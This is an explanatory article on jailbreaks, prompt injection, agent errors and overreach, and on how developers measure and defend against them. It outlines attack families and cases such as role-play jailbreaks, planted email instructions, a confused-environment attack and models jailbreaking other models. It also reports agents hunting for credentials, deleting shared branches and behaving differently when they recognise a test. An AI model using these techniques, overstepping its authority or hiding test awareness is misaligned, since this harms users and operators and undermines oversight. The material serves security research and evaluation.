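# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and whether AI agents can be left unsupervised

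## What jailbreaks, prompt injections and agent errors are

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a few characters at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train these models to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers connect them to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent is a language model that uses such tools to work on a task over many steps. People now give agents work they used to do themselves, from sorting email to changing the code of live software.

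Four kinds of failure matter when an agent works unsupervised. The user can write prompts that get the model to bypass its safeguards, which is a jailbreak. A third party can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is prompt injection. The agent can also get the task wrong without anyone interfering (ordinary error) or do more than anyone permitted (overreach). These failures have different causes and victims, and a defence against one may do nothing to prevent another.

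### One row of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, called the context. Tokens are words or fragments of words. In a typical application, the context begins with the system prompt, where the developer describes what the application is for and how the model should behave. The user's message comes next, followed by the model's replies and any documents the software has fetched. Special tokens called role tags mark where each part begins and whose it is, but the model processes these tags with the same computation as all the other tokens.

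Most software keeps commands separate from data. For example, a word processor does not carry out instructions typed into a letter. A language model has no separate place for data, so it can treat data as instructions even when there is no attacker. Simon Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, relays an example from Jeff Harris of OpenAI: an audio model meant to read aloud the words "What is the capital of Italy" would often say "Rome" instead.

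### Refusing some requests and ranking the rest

After its initial training on enormous amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, which teaches it to refuse some requests. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, required them to obey users and developers except in certain categories. In those categories, the models should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

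Further training also teaches the model whose instructions count for more. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when two conflict. For example, a user's request for help making a bomb conflicts with a safety boundary that outranks any user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the February 2025 version from highest to lowest: platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, guideline (a default that users and developers can change) and untrusted text. Web pages, emails and tool results normally count as untrusted text. The model may use the information in them, but any instructions they contain have no authority of their own.

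The ranking is a learned tendency, not a guarantee, and the model has to infer from the tokens who each part of the context came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models do this, using probes that read from a model's internal activity what role each token registers as. When they removed all the role tags from a conversation, text in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as the model's own reasoning, at 83% on average. When they put such text under the user's tag, the style had more influence than the tag. Attackers can exploit this because they can choose the style of their text, even though the provider controls the tags.

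Willison (2026) reports from the same research that rewording the attack texts to keep their meaning but no longer resemble the expected style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. The two versions are nearly identical to a human reader.

### From model to agent

By itself, a model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer describes the available tools in the context, along with a format for requesting them. When the model produces a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out, for example by running a search or sending a message. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. It can request more tools this way until it produces a final answer.

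Willison's usual example is a personal assistant with tools for searching and writing email. Its user can ask it to find the latest message about a trip, pick out the flight number and forward it to a partner, without spelling out every step. With these tools, the model's output has effects in the world, and its context includes text by people the user has never met, in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

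### The four failures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its developer meant to block. The person attempting it is usually the model's own user. In one well-known example, a user asks for a napalm recipe by presenting the request as a story that a grandmother used to tell. If the jailbreak works, the user gets what they wanted, so the harm falls on other people or on the developer's reputation.

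In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an email assistant might open a message that asks it to send the latest sales figures to an outside address, and send them even though its user never asked it to. The victim is the user or the company that runs the agent (the operator). The damage depends on what the agent can access. Someone who hijacks a translation program with no tools and no private data can only make it produce bad translations.

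An ordinary error is a mistake an agent makes while following instructions from someone entitled to give them, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of a safeguard for the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent that treats a shared resource as a test copy. The agent is trying to carry out a legitimate instruction, but it changes something other people depend on.

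Overreach, which also involves no attacker, is when an agent takes actions that its user or operator did not authorise. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. Some cases in 2026 went much further, including one in which agents in a British government test targeted real organisations (Willison, 2026).

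| Failure | Who causes it | Who is usually harmed | What rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Other people, or the developer | The developer's limits on what help the model gives |
| Prompt injection | A third party who writes something the agent reads | The user or operator | Untrusted content has no authority to give orders |
| Ordinary error | Nobody on purpose | The user, and anyone who shares the system | None about authority; the result is incorrect |
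| Overreach | The agent, with no attacker | The user, the operator or outsiders | The limits of what the user or operator authorised |

Error and overreach are the hardest to tell apart. One workable test is whether the user's request would have permitted the action if the agent had been right about the facts. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job" and an agent that picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Nobody would have objected if that job had been the user's, so this was an error. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code), and it began deleting those on the shared server too. The agent had no facts wrong about the branches but read a vague request as broad permission, so this was overreach. Anthropic also classes a similar incident as overreach, even though it traces that incident to "a misinterpreted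 instruction".

Anthropic lists another cause of dangerous actions, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. In March 2026, before that summer's incidents, the company wrote that it did not see this in practice. Such a model would be overreaching by the definition above, since nobody authorised its actions.

### Where the name came from, and why people mix it up with jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that text submitted to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for translation could make the model print a taunt instead. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an insecure website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a malicious visitor can type something that the database executes as a command.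 Programmers fixed this by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that such a fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

Willison popularised the term but was not the first to use it. He later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the company had privately reported the flaw itself to OpenAI ten days earlier, on 3 May.

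In those first examples, the attacker was the application's own user and the victim was its developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which someone other than the user prompts the application by planting text in data it is likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing chat. This kind matters most for agents, and OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called it simply "prompt injections" in October 2025. Overriding a chatbot's system prompt to get forbidden help is better classed as jailbreaking, although Willison's original definition of prompt injection covers that case too.

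This shift in meaning causes some of the confusion, as does the fact that both attacks consist of cleverly chosen text. Schulhoff (2024) admits in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* to having long thought that jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. Two standard catalogues of security threats, from OWASP and MITRE, still classify it that way, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The two attacks also overlap, because many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides the prompt also removes a safeguard.

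Willison's practical objection to merging the terms seems right. A company may buy a "prompt injection" filter whose makers trained it on jailbreaks. The filter will catch a jailbreak that asks for a grandmother's napalm recipe but let through a polite request to forward the sales figures, because that request contains nothing forbidden and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

### Hard cases

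A user may paste a document into the conversation without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. The text arrives under the user's tag, but someone else wrote it. Authorship is a better criterion than the tag, so this is prompt injection. It is an awkward case because ranking instructions by source would put the attacker's words at the user's level. Håkon Måløy demonstrated something close to this in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document could alter the user's draft and copy themselves into it, so that the draft could spread them to later ones. If the user knew about the hidden text and pasted it in to get around the model's refusals, this would be a jailbreak.

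Someone can write a prompt injection without meaning any harm. In 2024 somebody built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for Willison's software and asked it about the meaning of life. It answered as a "witty gerbil" because the release notes contained a sample prompt asking a model to play one. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection, and it fits the definition because the model followed a third party's instruction in retrieved content.

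An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds. Someone who asks a coding agent to run a project's tests expects it to follow the steps in the project's manual. Willison imagines a manual in which one of those steps installs a malicious package. An agent that installed it would be following the manual, as its user expects. This is still injection, because the attacker wrote the step to steer the agent, but a rule such as "never act on untrusted text" would block the job along with the attack.

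It can also be hard to say whether a request to fix code is a jailbreak, because the model must find a security hole to repair it, and anyone who compares the code before and after can see where it was. In June 2026 such a request was central to a dispute over Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model to which the US government restricted access. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the model had refused to review code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it, which she considered the model working as intended. Anthropic called what the government had described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both descriptions can be defended, because whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to block, and a model can't follow a rule that blocks finding flaws but allows repairing them.

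An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. The agent unpacked an archive and then ran ordinary-looking code, which silently loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard component. Willison first presented this as prompt injection. On 30 August 2026, after a reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction, Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack". It is best understood as an agent error that an attacker has arranged. A filter that searches incoming text for planted commands would miss it, as would a test that counts only obeyed commands.

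### Why unsupervised use depends on all four

Unsupervised use means letting an agent act without a person approving its steps or checking its results before they take effect. That person may be a weak safeguard, but can notice a strange recipient on an email, a wrong job number or a login the agent should not be using. Without that check, the model's errors take effect unless another safeguard stops them.

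Guidance on when to supervise agents often covers only one of these dangers. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison recommends with some reservations, covers prompt injection. It requires supervision when an agent handles untrustworthy input, can reach sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally, all in one session. An agent that reads only its owner's files meets just two of these three conditions, so the rule doesn't require supervision even if the agent has full control of a company's main database and could wreck it. Anthropic's log includes agents attempting to alter a production database with no attacker involved.

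Jailbreaks also matter when an agent is left unsupervised, even though a user who jailbreaks an agent isn't asking for protection. An operator who offers an agent to the public is leaving it alone with strangers, and some of them will want it to do harm. Attackers can also combine jailbreaks with prompt injection. A third party who has hijacked an agent may want something that the model would refuse even its own user, and a jailbreak could overcome that refusal. Willison also points out that jailbreaking techniques can defeat injection defences that rely on another model to spot the attack.

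## How resistance to attack is measured

Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often attacks on it succeed. Testers, or red-teamers, find out by attacking it themselves in scenarios that each have a task for the agent, a place where the attacker can put text, and a forbidden result, such as a payment to the wrong account. The usual measure is the attack success rate. When testers make many attempts on each scenario, they can report the rate as the share of all attempts that succeeded (per attempt) or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded (per scenario).

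The two rates can differ widely. In spring 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a month-long public competition to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. Yet attackers got every agent in the competition to break its rules at least once, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025).

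Testers also report success within k attempts, the chance that an attacker who gets k tries at a scenario succeeds at least once. A safeguard can lower the success rate of a single attempt without helping much against a persistent attacker. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a report on the model's tests) includes an example from an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, however, attackers succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9% with them, an increase that may be due to chance.

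### Success over repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Real results can differ greatly from this formula's predictions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, for which Gray Swan had selected competition attacks that worked on several models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, copied the attack success rates from Anthropic's chart: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred.

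| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Predicted if all scenarios were equally weak | Predicted if 37% of scenarios never broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Successes cluster in the weak ones, and once those have broken, further attempts mostly go to scenarios that rarely or never break. The last column of the table illustrates this by assuming that 63% of scenarios each break on 7.5% of attempts and the rest never do, which reproduces the three reported figures almost exactly. A smoother spread of difficulty could also fit those figures, and the rate would then keep rising after a hundred attempts, so the match doesn't prove that the other 37% are safe.

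An average can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular agent. In the illustration, an agent whose work resembled the strong scenarios would be safe, while attacks on one whose work resembled the weak scenarios would succeed within ten attempts 54% of the time. The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 12.5% at one attempt, 2.7 times the rate for Opus 4.5, and 92.0% at a hundred attempts, only 1.5 times the rate for Opus 4.5. Willison concluded that developers should design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through.

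Clustering is easier to see when a developer publishes both rates. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If the successes had been spread at random across the scenarios, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one.

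### When no attack succeeds

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This limit is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failed attempts with no successes, the limit is about 3%, and a tester needs about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

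The rule gives a reliable bound only if the trials it counts are independent. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23%, while counting scenarios gives 2.3%. The ten attempts on a scenario share the same task, web page, tools and model. If the agent resists one because the task gives it no reason to open the payment page, it will probably resist the other nine for the same reason. An adaptive attacker also builds each attempt on the last. The 2.3% bound is therefore safer, but it still assumes that the scenarios Anthropic chose resemble what the agent will meet in use.

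A larger count can be just as misleading if the attacks aren't independent. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from that prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.02%, but the attacks came from only six runs, and within each run the attacker kept refining its earlier attempts. Treating each run as one trial gives a bound of 39%, using the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few trials.

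The better reason to trust this filter is that it applies a fixed rule, which no argument can change. The test is weaker evidence, because the scoring program counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in its original spelling, which is almost exactly what the filter blocked. If the chatbot wrote a secret in altered form, both the filter and the scoring program could have missed it. Some of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells a tool for testing such defences.

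### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark replays a fixed list of attacks. Such lists are cheap to run and let testers try the same attacks on every model. But a developer can train a defence to stop the listed attacks without making it any better at stopping new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack to get around the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know how a defence works and for those who refine their attempts by trial and error.

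Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran automated attacks in a loop that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best to write better ones. One version calculated which changes to the text would most affect the model's output. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for attacks that worked. A third had a language model rewrite the most successful attacks so far. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. For each defence, the team chose the method it expected to work best.

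| Type of defence | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the real task or warn the model | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% against RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers; every case tried against StruQ; 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Separate models that filter out attacks | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
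| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Every case tried against Data Sentinel; 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the reported success rate of fixed attacks was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the two prompting defences against injection. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

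These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure. In the tests of filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. The researchers tested whether someone with ample resources could break each defence, and did not try to measure how much effort it took. They checked the successes by hand, because the models used as automatic graders can also be fooled. They think even a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

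Testers can also stop too soon. When Deep and colleagues ran 250 attacks against each defence, no protected chatbot revealed all its secrets. In longer runs, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed, the weakest after 39 rounds of ten attacks and the strongest after 277. The attacker made almost no progress for most of each run, then extracted nearly all the secrets in a single round. The k-attempt formula cannot predict this, because p jumps when the attacker finds an approach that works.

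Attackers can do better than a fixed list of attacks without the resources of Nasr's team. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that isn't told which defence the agent uses. Its only feedback is how many times a planted text succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, analyses why they did well or badly and writes a new one. The software plants the new text where agents with several different user requests will read it, then adds its score to the list.

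That was enough to defeat some defences that had looked perfect. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. When the agent ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, they succeeded only 4.6% of the time. PIGuard's failure rate is 0%, 4.6%, 28% or 71%, depending on the attacker, the model and the tasks, so a buyer needs to know which combination a figure describes.

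Ma and colleagues found two other ways in which an average can make a defence look better than it is. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence would have looked excellent there. Success also depended on how exact the user's instructions were. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said. People often delegate to an agent to avoid spelling out each action, so a test made up mostly of exact instructions will understate the danger. Several designs that restrict the agent's actions kept the success rate to 11% or less for every kind of request.

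### Many attacks but few ideas

Developers also train models on the successful attacks that their testers collect, but a study by He and colleagues found that a larger collection may not produce a more resistant agent. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack absent from their training.

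Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent. The most effective attack succeeded against it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller collection. The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

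Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on the study for a wider audience on 20 November, writing that agents trained on the larger set "came out easier to hijack". The comparison is between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either one easier to hijack than before. It is also small. The main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 the team picked because simple attacks already worked on them. In each of the other three combinations, the difference was only one or two tasks.

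The proposed explanation is that the tools kept finding the same attack. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by repeating that trick on other tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

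To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks of a kind the tools had not produced. If the tools had kept producing new strategies, the score should have risen as the collections of attacks grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell early in the run. A third tool, which they designed to reward new strategies, reached about 0.60.

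This is good evidence of repetition, but repetition better explains why extra attacks would add nothing than why they would do harm. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a closer test of harm. Adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* recommends that testers report how many techniques they covered alongside the success rate, but researchers have no common list of techniques to count against. Repetition also undermines the rule of three, because a thousand rewordings of one failed trick provide little more evidence than one trial.

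### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark reached this point within a year of the Opus 4.5 results. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had retired it because Claude models had nearly saturated it. Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and it is already close to saturation too. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time, and Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on the test.

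Saturation can mean that models have become more resistant, that the attacks have become familiar, or both, and testing with a fixed list of attacks cannot show which. How testers collect attacks also affects the ranking. Anthropic cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with other models on the new benchmark, because the competition that supplied the attacks included Gemini. Attacks developed partly against one model may work unusually well on it.

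Adaptive tests avoid some of this, but their results are hard to compare over time because the attacks improve. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning resisted all 200 attempts in every computer-use scenario, and Anthropic promised stronger attacks. In the July 2026 version of the test, 7.14% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. Stronger attacks could explain the difference, so it does not show that the newer model was weaker.

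### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, and a low attack success rate would then be weak evidence of how well it resists attacks in real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes try to pass a test they have detected, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake, which would bias the results the other way.

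Testers can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test just by reading its reasoning. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and changed its behaviour without mentioning either in its reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* compared about 32,000 responses from six models and found that whether a prompt looked like a test predicted changes in refusals more reliably than whether the model's reasoning mentioned a test, though this was only a correlation. The problem may also be hard to remove through training. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described removing examples that showed awareness of testing from a small training run, but the awareness increased anyway.

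Most of this evidence comes from tests of refusals and hidden goals, and nobody has shown how much prompt-injection results are distorted when models recognize that they are being tested. The possible distortion is still a reason to give extra weight to attacks on products in real use, where the model has fewer signs that it is in a test.

### Test attackers and real ones

The success rate within 200 attempts overstates the danger from, say, a stranger who sends a company one malicious email. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive" towards the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every further attempt.

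Nasr and colleagues follow the opposite convention, which is standard in computer security, and assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary rented processors. This test shows whether a determined attacker can get in, but estimating everyday risk also requires knowing how many such attackers there are and how many tries they get.

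The developers' reply is weaker than it first appears when an agent is unsupervised. Failed attempts expose an attacker only if a person or program is looking for them. An attacker can buy access to a popular product and practise on it privately, or practise on another model, since Zou reports that 15% to 50% of successful attacks also work on other models. Anthropic's coding test gave the attacker less freedom than its general description suggests, because the attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5. Anthropic also pointed out in the Opus 4.5 card that one malicious text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it, without its author having to choose a target.

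## Jailbreaks and the safeguards against them

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own computers, so every request and answer passes through software that the user can't change. Developers use this control to put several safeguards around the model, so that one may stop what another misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of AI developers, covers safeguards both inside the model and in the system around it.

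### Layers of defence

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on similar-looking harmless requests paired with answers. This requires no extra computation when the model runs. But the same model interprets the request, infers the user's purpose and determines whether to help, so a prompt that causes it to infer the wrong purpose also changes the decision.

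Safety classifiers are separate models, usually much smaller than the main model, that check each exchange. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the answer and can stop it partway. A third kind uses the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Activation classifiers can be small and fast because the main model has already interpreted the text. They may also catch a disguised request once the main model has deciphered it.

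A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer rather than a refusal, so the developer can set the classifiers to flag more borderline requests. However, the fallback only withholds the help Fable 5 could give beyond what Opus 4.8 can, and attackers can learn from the notice which wordings the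 classifiers catch.

Other safeguards depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI also monitors those accounts across more of their conversations. Both companies loosen the limits for vetted security professionals, whose work often looks like an attack.

The last layer is monitoring after the model has answered. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring can lead the company to close an account, though it can't take back an answer. It also provides examples of new techniques, which the company can use to retrain the classifiers.

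If three layers each missed a tenth of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the misses are related, because an unfamiliar technique may be absent from every layer's training data. More attacks therefore get through than this calculation suggests, and testers have to attack the whole system to measure how many more.

### Families of attack

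Most jailbreaks belong to a few families, which put pressure on different layers.

| Family | What the attacker does | Layer under most strain | Layer best placed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Presents the forbidden answer as fiction or as a character's speech | Refusal training | Output classifiers, since dangerous instructions look much the same inside a story |
| Disguise | Hides the request in unusual characters, codes or euphemisms | Input classifiers, especially if they are weaker readers than the main model | Activation and output classifiers |
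| Splitting | Divides a task into parts that each look innocent | Every layer that judges one message or conversation at a time | Account-level limits and later monitoring |
| Long persuasion | Moves a conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject | Refusal training, and classifiers that read only the latest message | Classifiers that read the whole conversation |
| Automated search | Has a program try many variations and keep the best | Any layer with a fixed boundary | Account-level limits, because the search triggers many blocks |

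Most early tests used single messages, so they missed attacks that rely on persuasion over a long conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared people with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. Human testers, conversing over several turns, succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences that had limited automated attacks to single-digit success rates.

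Jailbreaking a model through persuasion no longer requires a person. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a general instruction to jailbreak other models, then let them proceed without further human help. The four models held conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests, with a reported overall success rate of 97.14%.

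That figure equals 68 of the 70 requests. It pools all the pairings of attacker and target, so a request counts as broken if the jailbreak worked on just one target. Among individual targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful grade of answer to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about the safeguards on the models of late 2026. Its lasting finding is that someone with no skill at jailbreaking can now hand the work to an ordinary model.

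### How much harder jailbreaking has become

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic presented in January 2025, were an early sign that developers could make jailbreaking much harder. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what users may ask about, such as ordinary chemistry, and what they may not, such as chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, then rewrites them in other languages and styles and in the forms of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

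In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic described the successor in January 2026. The first version's output classifier read answers in isolation, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words that the user had defined earlier in the conversation. The new classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, a lightweight check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. According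 to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for finding jailbreaks in systems whose internals the attacker can't see. An attacker normally learns only whether a request was blocked. The method turns those yes-or-no results into a gradual score that a program can improve. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It also triggered a great many blocks, which is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as single conversations.

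AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In 2025 it compared two models released six months apart and found that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The 2026 results are harder to read as a trend.

| Date | System | Who tried | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | New Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic's testers | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
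| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours | Universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Bug-bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | AISI | Hours, then days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to agent tasks |

CNAS presents AISI's Fable 5 result as part of a new era of easier jailbreaking. Anthropic described the result at launch as "progress towards" a universal jailbreak, and wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. These accounts are compatible if AISI's technique worked on some forbidden tasks but not on a wide range of them. The meaning of "universal" also varies. In the Constitutional Classifiers tests it meant getting detailed answers to all eight target questions, while CNAS uses it for techniques that may work across unrelated subjects.

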